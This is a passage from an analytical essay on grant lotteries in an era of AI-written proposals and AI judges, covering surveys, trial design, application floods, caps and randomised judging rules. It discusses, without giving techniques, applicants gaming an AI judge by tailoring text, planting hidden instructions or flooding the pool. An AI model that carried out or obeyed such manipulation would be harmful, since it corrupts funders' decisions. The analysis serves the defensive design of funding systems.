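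Liu and colleagues had expected more change. They think the likely reason is that applicants still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw. They suggest that supporters of lotteries may have overstated the time saved, and that lotteries may save time only where there is little or no peer review. The survey could also have missed time saved later, since an applicant who passes the panel but loses the draw can resubmit the proposal unchanged.

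Another possible explanation is that applicants in the draw had good odds. About 22% of Explorer applications entered the pool and 14% won, so an applicant in the pool had a 65% chance on average. If applicants are equal and luck follows a bell curve, the formula above gives a return to effort only about 15% lower than if the Council had funded the same number outright by rank. With Gross and Bergstrom's perfect panel and example values, the draw would cut a given applicant's effort by nearly half. The survey is easier to reconcile with the smaller figure, because the average fall in time spent would be only about 8% even if everyone who reported spending less time had halved it. But the survey is little guide to a draw in which only one applicant in four wins.

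The survey has other weaknesses. It relied on memory, in some cases of an application written more than five years earlier, and four respondents said it was hard to recall how much time they had spent. Applicants had to guess how they would have behaved without a lottery, because the Council had no comparable scheme without one. Winners were also much more likely to reply. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 61% of those who won funding responded, compared with 24% of those the panel declined. And the Council itself sent the survey, though the answers were anonymous.

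Response rates matter most for the questions about whether a lottery was acceptable. Of all respondents, 63% accepted one for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Among the earlier applicants, 78% of winners accepted it, but only 44% of those the panel had declined. Weighting the earlier applicants' answers to match the actual mix of outcomes in those years lowers their support from 55% to 50%.

Respondents were less keen on using lotteries for other types of grant, with 40% in favour and 37% opposed. Ten respondents suggested funding outstanding applications outright and drawing lots among the rest. That would preserve the incentive to write an exceptional proposal, but it would bring back the automatic awards that a maximum-score attack can capture.

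### Drawing lots before the review

A funder can save applicants more work by holding the lottery before they write full proposals. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) examines Freiraum, the German fund for university teaching mentioned earlier. In 2024 Freiraum received 6,033 expressions of interest of up to 1,500 characters each. The foundation that runs it checked them for eligibility and drew 500 by lot. Those applicants could then submit a proposal of up to 9,000 characters for peer review. Of the 500, 461 did, and 152 won funding.

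Luebber and colleagues asked applicants how long the work had taken. An expression of interest took the applicant 6.1 hours on average, and collaborators another 4.6. A full proposal took the applicant 39 hours and collaborators 33. They valued everyone's time at €40 an hour and added the costs of reviewing and administration, for a total of €4.19 million in the 2024 round. They estimated that an ordinary call, with full proposals from the start, would have cost €13.13 million, which makes the lottery-first process 68% cheaper.

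Freiraum never ran that ordinary call, so Luebber and colleagues simulated it by asking applicants how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without a lottery. At their hourly rates, each full proposal costs about €3,000 to write and review, so their total implies roughly 4,000 proposals. Only about 16% of applicants answered the survey, and keen applicants may have been more likely both to answer and to say they would have applied anyway. Still, the lottery-first process would be cheaper if more than about 1,400 of the 6,033 applicants would have written a full proposal.

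The simulation also assumes that people would have spent as long on a proposal in an ordinary call as the lottery winners did. Once they submitted, the lottery winners had about a one in three chance of funding, compared with about 4% in the ordinary call. Applicants facing the lower odds might have worked less because they were unlikely to win, or more because the competition was tougher. The study can't show which, so the 68% measures the saving from having fewer people write long proposals, not a change in how hard each person works.

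Some of that saving may not require a lottery. The Dam Foundation, a Norwegian funder, reported cutting the overall writing effort by nearly half with a two-stage process, according to RoRI's *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. The American biology divisions had saved little with the same approach, so it doesn't guarantee a reduction. With a lottery, applicants also can't improve their odds by perfecting the short form. Even so, Freiraum's applicants and their collaborators spent about 65,000 hours on expressions of interest, compared with about 33,000 on full proposals. Much of that time probably went into working out the project, which anyone drawn would have needed to do anyway.

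The study's only real before-and-after comparison concerns women. In 2022, Freiraum accepted proposals on a first-come, first-served basis and closed the call at 600. Women made up 40.8% of applicants and 38.0% of winners that year. After the lottery replaced this system, they made up about 45% of applicants and 47% of winners in both 2023 and 2024. The lottery may have helped by reducing the work of applying. In *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (Times Higher Education, 2025), Luebber said that a 40-page application with a 2% success rate demands a lot of resources. But the race to submit first may itself have put some women off, and the study had no comparison group to separate the lottery's effect from that of other changes after 2022.

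About half of applicants preferred the lottery-first process to an ordinary call and 48% preferred the ordinary call, although 84% favoured the lottery for the amount of work involved. Luebber and several colleagues had argued for this kind of process in *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first* before they evaluated it. They did not get permission to read the full proposals. Reviewers rated the quality as roughly what they had expected. This is reassuring, but it does not show whether applicants put in more or less effort.

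Applicants have much more reason to game the review if the draw comes before it rather than after. In the earlier example, ten awards of £50,000 went to a draw from the 40 highest-scoring of 100 applications, which made a manipulated score worth £12,500. The funder could instead draw 25 applicants first, invite them to write full proposals, and fund the best ten. Those 25 would decide whether to game knowing that a top-ten score was worth the full £50,000. An applicant whose gaming would cost £20,000 would therefore have a good reason to do it only if the draw came first.

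Holding the lottery first doesn't change the most that applicants who game can win, as long as their share stays the same. If 30 of the 100 applicants would game, an average of 7.5 of them would be among the 25 drawn, and they could win 7.5 awards, the same as in the draw from the top 40. But a lottery held first does nothing to discourage gaming by the applicants it selects, so the share who game might well be higher. The advantage is that the funder has far fewer full proposals to examine, and therefore more time to check each one for manipulation.

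### Useful effort and gaming

Less effort benefits a funder only if the lost effort was wasteful. Some of the time that applicants spend on a proposal improves the project, for instance when they run a pilot study, find a better method or drop an idea that won't work. Gross and Bergstrom allow for this by assuming that writing a proposal brings researchers benefits worth a third of the effort. Gaming raises the score without improving the project. A draw reduces the reward for a higher score, whether the applicant got it by improving the project or by gaming.

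How a draw changes the balance between useful work and gaming depends on what each costs. If an applicant can do a little or a lot of each, and each extra unit costs more than the last, a smaller expected reward tends to reduce both. But gaming an AI judge often has a low fixed cost, so a draw can discourage useful work without discouraging gaming. Suppose an applicant outside the top 40 could reach the very top either by spending £15,000 on a pilot study or by spending £100 on rewriting the proposal for the judge. Under strict ranking, either is worth doing because it would win £50,000. In a draw from the top 40, either gives a one-in-four chance of winning, worth £12,500 on average, so the pilot study is no longer worth its cost but the rewriting still is.

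A draw can discourage gaming more than honest effort when gaming takes a lot of work. It might deter an applicant from spending weeks fabricating results, but not from spending an afternoon clarifying a muddled plan. Most forms of gaming specific to AI judges, however, take little work.

The same hour of revision can make a plan clearer to human readers and tailor it to what the AI judge scores highly, so a survey question about hours cannot separate the two kinds of effort.

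None of the studies of funding lotteries described here measured gaming. The Explorer survey covered time and approach, and the Freiraum study counted hours and applicants. Laboratory experiments have generally found more cheating when people compete for prizes than when each person is paid for their own results, which suggests that weaker competition might reduce cheating. But those experiments compared competition with no competition, and applicants in a partial lottery still compete to get into the pool.

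### What a trial would need

A funder could settle much of this with a randomised trial, in which chance decides which applicants face a lottery. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked out what a trial might involve if it compared the benefit to patients from health research chosen by lottery and by committee. It would need 264 funded projects to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. At a 20% success rate, that means 1,320 applications, which a large funder would take about 7.3 years to process. The results for patients would follow at least ten years later.

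In *Power Calculations*, a worked example from the research network J-PAL, Leier and Smith reach similar numbers for a trial of whether winning a grant leads to more publications. The trial would need 2,160 proposals to detect 1.25 extra papers over five years, if the researchers could use past publications and other characteristics to explain much of the variation between applicants. With less of that information, it would need 4,016, far more than the 2,450 available to their hypothetical funder.

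A trial of effort or gaming could be much smaller and faster than a trial of outcomes, because it could use every application and not just the funded ones. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in preparation time would take 264 applications, instead of the 264 awards needed to detect the same difference in outcomes such as papers or benefits to patients. The funder could also measure preparation time at the application deadline. The table gives approximate totals for other cases, using standard formulas, an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The figures for preparation time use the 39 hours that Freiraum applicants reported for a full proposal, with a standard deviation of 20 hours.

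| Outcome | Difference to detect | Applications needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 39 hours to 33 | 350 |
| Share gamed, if checkers find every case | 10% to 5% | 860 |
| Share gamed, if checkers find half the cases | 10% to 5%, recorded as 5% to 2.5% | 1,800 |
| Share gamed, if gaming is rare | 2% to 1% | 4,600 |

La Caixa's biomedical programme received 714 applications in 2025, so it could test for the drop from 10% to 5% in two rounds. Explorer Grants received 394 applications in seven years, which is too few for that test.

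The timing of the randomisation matters more than the numbers. In Stafford and colleagues' example, applications are assigned to the lottery or the committee after they are submitted, which is too late to affect what people wrote. To test effort, a funder has to tell applicants which rule they face before they start. The funder could randomly divide the applicants to one call into two groups, set aside half the money for each, and tell one group that the highest scores will win and the other that there will be a draw. Both groups would need to have the same AI judge and know that it will score them.

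Some funders might prefer to assign whole calls to one rule or the other because this is easier to explain, but the trial would then need more applications. Applicants to the same call tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. With 30 applications per call and a modest correlation of 0.05 between applications in the same call, the trial would need about 2.45 times as many applications, or roughly 2,100, to detect the drop from 10% to 5%.

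Stafford and colleagues also describe a cheaper "shadow experiment", in which a funder makes its decisions as usual and calculates which of the same applications a lottery would have chosen. This works well for outcomes such as the diversity of winners, but it can't measure changes in effort or gaming, because the applicants didn't expect a lottery when they wrote their proposals.

Measuring gaming would be the hardest part of a trial. Stafford and colleagues list questionable research practices among the possible harms of a lottery. They propose that two researchers code each application against a set framework, but warn that the coding would be subjective. Hidden instructions are easier to count, because software can detect them. To detect writing tailored to the AI judge, human experts could score every application without knowing which group it was in. The trial could then test whether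 the AI judge's scores exceed the experts' by a smaller margin in the lottery group. Preparation time would also be worth recording, because a fall in gaming would be less welcome if useful work had fallen just as much.

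## Does a lottery bring in more applications when AI can write them?

A draw can change who applies as well as how hard each applicant works. Researchers who expect to rank well below the winners have little reason to apply under a strict ranking, but a draw gives some of them a reason to try. The extra applications give reviewers more to read and make the pool worse if they are weak or gamed. AI matters here because it reduces the work of applying.

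### Why noisier judging attracts more applicants

Adda and Ottaviani, in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (2024), model the decision to apply. Each researcher knows the merit of their own project and applies if

chance of winning × value of the award ≥ cost of applying

The panel sees only a noisy signal of each applicant's merit and funds the applicants with the highest signals until the money runs out. Stronger researchers are more likely to win, so researchers apply if and only if their merit is above a certain level. The weakest applicant's chance of winning equals the cost of applying divided by the value of the award.

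Adda and Ottaviani prove that, with a fixed budget, noisier judging always brings more applications. Noise makes an applicant's chance of winning depend less on merit, so strong applicants lose more often. If the weakest applicant's chance stayed the same, the panel would make fewer awards and have money left over. To spend it, the panel has to accept lower scores, which raises everyone's chance and makes applying worthwhile for some researchers who had stayed out. These newcomers have weaker projects, so the average quality of funded work falls.

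Adda and Ottaviani tested the prediction on the European Research Council (ERC), which divides its money among subject panels in proportion to the applications each receives. A 2014 reform made panels compete for money across all disciplines instead of only within their own broad domain. They estimated the noise in each field from reviewers' grades at the Research Council of Norway. After the reform, a field with one standard deviation more noise attracted about 0.4 standard deviations more applications. Funding for the social sciences and humanities, where reviewers disagreed more, rose by 60%, and funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

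The noise in that test came from disagreement among reviewers rather than an announced draw. The ERC also allocated money according to application numbers, which strengthens the effect, so a lottery with a fixed budget should attract fewer extra applicants than these figures suggest. But a draw affects the decision to apply in much the same way, because everyone in the pool has the same chance regardless of the quality of their project.

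The effect is larger when AI reduces the work of writing an application. Suppose a funder draws ten awards of £50,000 from all applications above a threshold. Forty researchers have projects good enough to clear it, and many others have weak projects with a 10% chance of clearing it by mistake. If all 40 researchers with strong projects apply, a weak application has at most a 2.5% chance of an award (0.1 × 0.25), worth £1,250 on average. Researchers with weak projects stay out if an application takes £5,000 of work. If AI cuts that to £500, they keep applying until the expected value of one more weak application falls to £500, which happens when there are 600 weak applications. On average, 60 of these clear the threshold, the pool grows to 100, and weak projects win six of the ten awards.

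Under strict ranking, those 600 researchers would still not apply if the judge's mistakes could get them over the threshold but not into the top ten. A more accurate judge would also deter them from applying under a lottery. If it passed only 1% of weak applications, each would be worth at most £125, which is less than the reduced cost of writing one.

### The British Academy's experience

The British Academy's Small Research Grants, which pay up to £10,000 over two years, offer the best evidence on how a lottery affects application numbers. The scheme received over 1,100 applications in its most recent round, up from about 600 before the lottery, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. The Academy called this a rise of about 70%, although those round numbers imply more than 80%.

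The lottery began in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so AI could account for some of the growth. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the small grants with the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, which did not use the lottery. It subtracted the change in fellowship applicants from the change in small-grant applicants and found that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year, or about 250 in each of the scheme's two annual rounds.

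This comparison removes the effect of AI only if AI would have raised applications to both kinds of scheme equally. AI may help more with small grants, which researchers can apply for at almost any point in their careers. Still, applications for the Academy's postdoctoral fellowships grew by only 14% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* (2026). At that rate, 600 applications for small grants would have become about 680, far fewer than 1,100.

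The mix of applicants also changed. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 19% of applications, up from 13%, and won 17% of awards, up from 11%, according to the British Academy. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that ethnic minority researchers as a whole submitted 35% of applications, up from 25%, and won 34% of awards, up from 19%, so their share of awards nearly matched their share of applications after the change. Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, said that people who had previously ruled themselves out had started applying, which Shah had not anticipated.

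This entry effect differs from the one in the model. Some of these researchers may have had good projects but doubted that a prestigious panel would choose them. The share of applications that passed the quality threshold stayed around 60% in each round of the lottery while the total grew, which suggests that the newcomers were not much weaker. But a decline in quality could have gone unnoticed if applicants used AI to make weak proposals read better.

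The odds were also good enough to attract people with serious projects. Schulz (2024), writing for the grants-software company SmartyGrants, reported that the scheme funded 27% of about 900 applications a round. Because 60% passed the threshold, an application in the draw had about a 45% chance of being funded.

### Growth without a lottery

Applications have also risen sharply at funders that rank proposals. RoRI found that applications to 12 funders rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies growth of about 34% in 2025 alone. Applications to the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose by 142% between 2022 and 2025.

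Most of the Marie Curie growth came in one year. The scheme received 10,360 proposals in 2024 and about 17,000 in 2025, and the success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%, according to Science Business' *"Coin toss" competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. Some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 were not funded.

James Wilsdon, RoRI's executive director, thinks AI probably caused a significant part of the increase. But Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that he and Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, also wrote that nobody can yet establish exactly how AI is linked to the change. Some of the pressure may instead come from rejected researchers having to apply again, since applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it funded halved,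 according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

The wider eligibility window mentioned earlier makes the 60% rise in applications for the 2027 ERC Starting Grants harder to interpret. Research POP also mentions more applications from outside the European Union. However, applications had already risen by 22.4% the year before, under the old rules, according to the ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). Another rise of that size would have brought the total to about 5,900. The other 1,800 or so of the 7,710 applications would then be due to wider eligibility and any acceleration in growth.

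Applications for ERC Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, also rose, by 37% between 2024 and 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). A wider eligibility window for recent doctoral graduates cannot explain this increase.

A funder that introduced a lottery now would therefore probably see applications rise even if the lottery attracted no one. To measure the lottery's effect, it would need a similar scheme without a lottery for comparison, as the British Academy had.

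Ranking can also become a lottery in practice when most proposals score close to the top, because small chance differences in reviewing then decide who wins. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that researchers who see this have every incentive to submit as many proposals as possible. In Adda and Ottaviani's model, noise also attracts applicants, whether it comes from reviewers or from a random number generator.

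### Polished proposals as a signal of quality

A written proposal can help a funder identify good projects in two ways. First, applying takes time, which discourages people who don't think their idea is worth it. A survey cited by Adda and Ottaviani found that lead researchers in astronomy and psychology spent an average of 116 hours on an application. Second, in the contest model described earlier, a strong proposal takes less work to write about a good idea than about a poor one, so the quality of the proposal is some evidence of the quality of the idea.

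AI weakens both. Rees said that the cost of producing one more application "falls to zero" with AI agents, which can write and submit applications with little supervision (Times Higher Education, *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*, 2026). An agent can also write as fluently about a poor idea as about a good one. Rees said that the weakest applications get better while the best do not, which makes excellent ideas harder to tell from adequate ones.

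*When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that only about 5% of Marie Curie proposals in the latest evaluations scored below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in previous years. Because applications also grew, the number of proposals above the threshold almost doubled in a year, from about 8,300 to 16,150. If the 1,610 fellowships had been allocated by lottery among all proposals above the threshold, the threshold would have excluded very few proposals, and each of the rest would have had a 10% chance.

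Better ideas probably don't explain such a sudden change. Munger notes that scores had followed a steady pattern from 2018 to 2024, and that a rush of extra applicants would normally bring in weaker projects. But the timing alone doesn't prove that AI raised the scores. Even if it did, some of the increase could come from applicants explaining good projects better than before, which would make the scores more accurate.

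Evidence from the United States is also mixed. In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Northwestern University researchers examined 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), dated 2021 to 2025. Proposals that relied heavily on language models differed less from recently funded projects, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). At the NIH, such proposals were more likely to win funding and led to more early publications, but not more of the most highly cited ones. At the NSF, the researchers found neither association.

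The NIH proposals that relied on AI led to more publications, which suggests that AI did more than disguise bad projects. But researchers who adopted AI early may have been more productive anyway, and the study can't separate that from the effect of the writing. The loss of originality is a particular concern when AI judges proposals. La Caixa's screening tool favours proposals that resemble past ones, so applicants who use AI to imitate funded projects might do better with such a tool.

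### Drawing lots or judging people

Bulla and Mikula conclude that funders should stop trying to rank proposals finely and consider alternatives such as lotteries. They argue that AI has separated the form of a proposal from its scientific substance, and that scores now look more precise than reviewing is. The *Nature* report that Research POP summarises discusses a partial lottery for the ERC.

The argument for a lottery is strongest when a funder can no longer rank proposals. A draw then has little effect on which projects win, and reviewers stop spending time on distinctions they can't make. But a draw can't recover the information polished writing has hidden. If 95% of proposals pass the threshold, a weak project with a well-written proposal has the same chance as an excellent one. The draw also gives researchers a reason to submit more such proposals.

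Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on the written proposal and more on the lead researcher, the team and their past and current research. They would use AI to build a profile of each candidate from publications, collaborations, methods and career path. AI could then shortlist people whose record is consistent with their application. Ten years of work is harder to generate than a proposal, which AI can write in minutes, and submitting more proposals doesn't add to an applicant's record.

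The drawback is that past success would attract more money. Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge that this could harm early-career researchers, under-represented groups, less prestigious institutions and new fields. *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, a Future Campus opinion piece that favours funding people on past results, concedes the same weakness for early-career and risky research, but argues that no system has good information about them. Researchers can also game their records, since AI makes papers easier to write too.

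A heavy emphasis on past success could deter some of the people the lottery attracted to the British Academy's scheme. A funder could avoid this by using track records only to confirm that applicants can do the work, then drawing lots among those who can. The Academy's assessors already consider whether an applicant's track record suggests they can make a success of the project.

### Flooding the pool

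AI also lets one person or a small coordinated group submit many proposals at once. The earlier limit on gaming, that cheats win at most *f/q* of the awards, is only useful while the gamed share *f* is small. Suppose one party adds 100 passable entries to 100 honest ones. The gamed share is then 0.5, and with a draw from the top 40% the limit is 0.5/0.4, or 125%, so it no longer rules out cheats winning every award.

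How much the party wins depends on the scores and the rule. The table assumes ten awards and 40 honest applications above the quality threshold. "Passable" entries clear the threshold but score below those 40 and above the other 60 honest applications.

| Rule | Awards won by 100 passable entries | Awards won by 100 entries with maximum scores |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 0 | 10 |
| Ten drawn from top 40 | 0 | 10 |
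| Ten drawn from top 40% (80 applications) | 5 | 10 |
| Ten drawn from all above a fixed threshold | 7.1 | 7.1 |

A fixed threshold still does better than the other rules against entries with maximum scores. It does worst against a flood of mediocre proposals, because every entry that clears the threshold enters the lottery. Each honest application in the pool then has about a 7% chance of being selected, down from 25%. AI can easily produce passable text, so this attack needs no hidden instructions or knowledge of how the AI judge works.

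A lottery among a fixed number of top-scoring applications resists a flood of AI-written ones, but only as long as those score below the honest applications. Drawing from a top percentage is riskier, because the extra applications enlarge the pool.

The NIH had seen lead investigators "submitting large numbers of applications", according to UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. Almeida (2026) writes in *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*, a post on a grant-writing company's blog, that one submitted more than 40 in a single round, and attributes the figure to the NIH's own notice. The NIH ranks proposals, so people will try this even without a lottery.

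### Fees, caps and identity checks

A fee would make each extra entry less worthwhile. With a fixed threshold, a flooder's entries compete with one another, so each adds less than the one before. In the example, the first entry is worth about £12,200 and the 101st about £1,000. If each entry cost £20 to produce, the flooder would profit from adding more until it had about 960 in the pool. At £500 each, it would stop at about 160, and at £5,000 each, at about 23.

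A fee large enough to stop flooding would therefore also deter honest researchers. Someone with an even chance of clearing the threshold can expect at most £6,250 from applying, so a £5,000 fee would leave at most £1,250 to cover the work of preparing the application. Fees would be hardest on people without an employer to pay the fee for them.

Caps on the number of applications per person burden honest applicants less. Since September 2025 the NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead investigator, apart from some training and conference grants, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*. That prevents one person from submitting a batch of 40, but in a lottery a cap of six could still let a minority of applicants hold most of the entries. If 20 of 100 applicants each sent six proposals and the rest sent one each, those 20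 would hold 120 of the 200 entries.

CRANE's cap is much tighter. Each member could lead only one proposal and appear on no more than two, so a party that wanted 100 entries would have needed 100 members to lead them. If it could recruit only five, and there were 100 honest proposals, the gamed share would be under 5%, and the *f/q* limit for a draw from the top 40% would be 12% of the awards.

A cap on submissions per person can stop one party from flooding the pool, but the total can still rise if thousands of researchers each decide that an application is now worth the effort. The ERC's 2027 programme allows one submission per person, with few exceptions, according to the University of Zurich's *ERC WP 2027 Changes to eligibility rules*, yet applications for Starting Grants rose by 60%.

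A funder can reduce those numbers by temporarily banning some unsuccessful applicants from reapplying. In April 2026 the ERC (2026) announced that it would extend its existing bans by a year. Its panels had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now had more than 250. The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules* reported that over 1,000 scientists signed an open letter in protest. Thirteen days after the announcement, the ERC (2026) dropped the extension for all its grants except Synergy Grants, which fund small groups of researchers.

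Bans are hard to justify in a lottery, because losing a draw isn't evidence of a proposal's quality. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* lets an applicant resubmit a proposal once, without changes if it cleared the threshold, but requires them to skip a round first. The Academy sets no limit on new proposals, provided they differ enough from earlier ones. AI makes a sufficiently different proposal easy to produce, so the rule limits repeat entries for one project more than total entries by one person.

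Other rules at the Academy make mass submission harder. Each proposal needs a supporting statement from a referee at another institution and approval from the applicant's employer, and current holders of the small grants cannot apply. AI can draft a referee's statement, but a real person still has to agree to submit it. CRANE similarly required membership, an eligible employer and a letter signed by a responsible officer of the institution. Such checks also make it harder to evade a cap by inventing applicants.

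UKRI plans to work with research organisations to manage demand for popular calls, which could mean a quota for each institution. A quota caps the number of applications, however easy they become to write. If 50 universities could each submit two proposals, the funder would receive at most 100. But the universities would have to choose which proposals to submit, and any bias in their choices would come before the draw. Rees has criticised funders for short-term fixes that pass work to universities in this way.

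Quotas and employer checks are also a problem for people without an institution. More than 40 holders of the British Academy's small grants are independent researchers, and the Academy's own staff check and approve their applications. This keeps the scheme open to them, but each application takes staff time, and a large number of AI-written proposals would quickly use that time up.

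## Does it help to randomise the judging instead of the award?

Caps and identity checks limit how many applications one party can send, but they don't stop anyone from tailoring an application to the AI judge. A funder might make tailoring harder by choosing the judge's model, instructions or criteria at random. Economists and computer scientists have studied several versions of this idea, mostly for human evaluators and simple scoring rules.

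### Hiding which measure will count

People who know how an assessor will measure them can concentrate on whatever raises the measure with the least effort. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, give the example of American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News ranked with fixed, published weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. To prevent this kind of gaming in civil service exams, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1830 that candidates shouldn't be able to tell which part of the syllabus the exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of it.

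Ederer and colleagues model an employer who needs a worker to do two tasks. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which. If the employer announces a rate of pay for each task, the worker tends to do only the easier one. Offering a choice of such contracts will not get both kinds of worker to work on both tasks. The employer can instead promise to decide at random which task earns the higher rate, and keep the result hidden until the work is finished.

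Suppose a worker has ten hours, and full pay is £120 an hour for the easier task and £100 an hour for the harder one. If the employer pays half these rates, the worker does only the easier task and earns £600. Now suppose a coin toss decides which task earns full pay and which earns nothing. Doing only the easier task brings either £1,200 or nothing, while dividing the time equally brings either £600 or £500. The equal split earns £50 less on average, but a cautious worker will prefer it because the pay is much more certain.

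Ederer and colleagues show that for any scheme with a hidden coin toss, an open contract could produce the same total effort with less risk to the worker. The hidden scheme is better for the employer only if the worker knows something the employer doesn't, dislikes risk enough to balance effort across the tasks, and does work that is much more valuable when balanced. Otherwise the employer does better to use an open contract and accept some gaming.

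The mechanism works poorly for grants of a fixed size. A cautious worker balances the tasks because the amount of pay varies. Ederer and colleagues point out that in a related model, where effort changes the chance of success but not the size of the payment, a coin toss gives even a cautious person no reason to balance tasks. An applicant who will win either £50,000 or nothing is in the same position, and wants the highest average chance of winning.

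Hiding the criterion still reduces the expected gain from gaming any one score. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the funder ranks applications on originality or on feasibility, and an applicant can game either score to the top. Gaming one score raises the chance of winning a £50,000 award from 0 to 0.5, which is worth £25,000, and gaming the other adds the same again. The applicant will game both if each costs less than £25,000, and most ways of gaming an AI judge cost less than that.

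The benefit also depends on what the funder hides. Unseen exams work because they make candidates study the whole syllabus, which is what the examiner wants. Similarly, applicants who do not know whether they will be judged on originality or feasibility have a reason to improve both. But if the funder hides only which of two AI models will apply the same criteria, applicants put the extra effort into scoring well with both models, which does not improve the research.

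### Relying less on scores that people can change

A funder can also discourage gaming by giving the score less influence. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies decisions in which putting more weight on data gives people more reason to manipulate it, which makes it less informative. The paper shows that the decision-maker should commit to giving the data less weight than would otherwise seem best.

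A simple example shows why. Suppose a funder wants each applicant's funding to match their merit, and sets funding at *w* times their score. Applicants differ in merit and in their knack for gaming, and the two are unrelated. The more weight the funder gives the score, the more people game it:

score = merit + *w* × knack for gaming

If merit and gaming ability each have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared gap between funding and merit is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴. It is 1.00 if the funder ignores the scores (*w* = 0), and the same if the funder follows them fully (*w* = 1), because gaming then adds as much error as the scores remove. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces it to 0.29.

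The funder has to commit to that weight in advance. With *w* at 0.59, applicants game only moderately, so once the scores arrive the funder could do better by raising the weight to 0.74. Applicants who expected this would game more from the start. If neither side could commit, the weight would settle at 0.68, with a gap of 0.32.

A funder could rely less on an AI score without using chance, by giving more weight to interviews or human reviewers. But if the AI score is all it has, a draw is one way to reduce the score's influence. The smooth lottery described earlier does this when the funder chooses a flatter slope. A publicly announced draw is also hard to abandon once the scores are in, which helps with the commitment problem.

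### Random rules when applicants adapt

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) examines when a random rule sorts people more accurately than a fixed one. In its model, a judge publishes a rule for accepting people, who can then spend resources to change their scores without changing how qualified they are. If nobody could change their score, randomness would never improve accuracy.

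A fixed rule can work well even when people adapt to it. In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100 and anyone who starts with at least 50 is qualified. Raising a score by one point takes effort worth a third of the value of acceptance. If the judge sets the bar at 52, an unqualified person on 49 would need effort worth as much as acceptance to reach it, so has no reason to try. The judge accepts everyone who is qualified and no one else, but people who start on 50 or 51 have to raise their scores even though they were already qualified.

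Raising the bar doesn't work when the scale has no higher score to require. In another example, half the applicants are unqualified and score 1, while the other half are qualified and score 2, the highest possible score. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half the value of acceptance. If the judge accepts only those who score 2, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores to 2, and the judge is right only 50% of the time. No other fixed rule does better. But if the judge accepts everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1, the gain from cheating only equals its cost. Nobody cheats, and the judge is right 75% of the time.

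The improvement depends on the cost of gaming. If raising a score costs a fraction *c* of the award's value, the judge has to accept a share 1 − *c* of the unqualified applicants to remove the incentive, and its accuracy is 50% plus half of *c*. With *c* at 0.5, that gives the 75% above. If rewriting an application costs £100 and the award is worth £50,000, *c* is 0.002 and the accuracy is 50.1%, barely better than chance. Random rules work best when manipulation is expensive, but AI judges are least likely to face expensive manipulation.

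Braverman and Garg also point out that a random rule is equivalent to a published list of fixed rules from which the judge later picks one at random. Randomising the judging can therefore produce the same odds as randomising the award. Suppose a funder has four judges who give the same scores but have pass marks of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and picks one judge at random for each application. An application that scores 6 has a 50% chance because two of the four judges would pass it, and each extra point adds 25 percentage points until the chance reaches 100%. The applicant faces a partial lottery, although the funder never draws lots among the applications. Random judging adds something beyond a random award only if the judges respond to different things, so that a change that raises one judge's score doesn't raise another's.

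Commitment is a problem here too. Once a random rule has stopped people from gaming their scores, the judge could be more accurate by dropping the randomness. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. They also warn that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical qualifications. They suggest that an institution may find it easier to restrict what the judge can see, which makes the information noisier, than to promise to ignore information it already has.

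### Unpredictability in public administration

Governments have long used unpredictability to control their own staff, a method the political scientist Christopher Hood calls "contrived randomness". A book Hood co-edited in 2004, quoted in Four Cultures' *Four types of institutional control*, defines it as controlling people by "more or less deliberately making their lives unpredictable in some way". In *Regulating the Public Sector*, Scott gives the examples of moving tax officials between posts at random and inspecting schools and prisons without notice, and adds that Hood thought governments underused the method.

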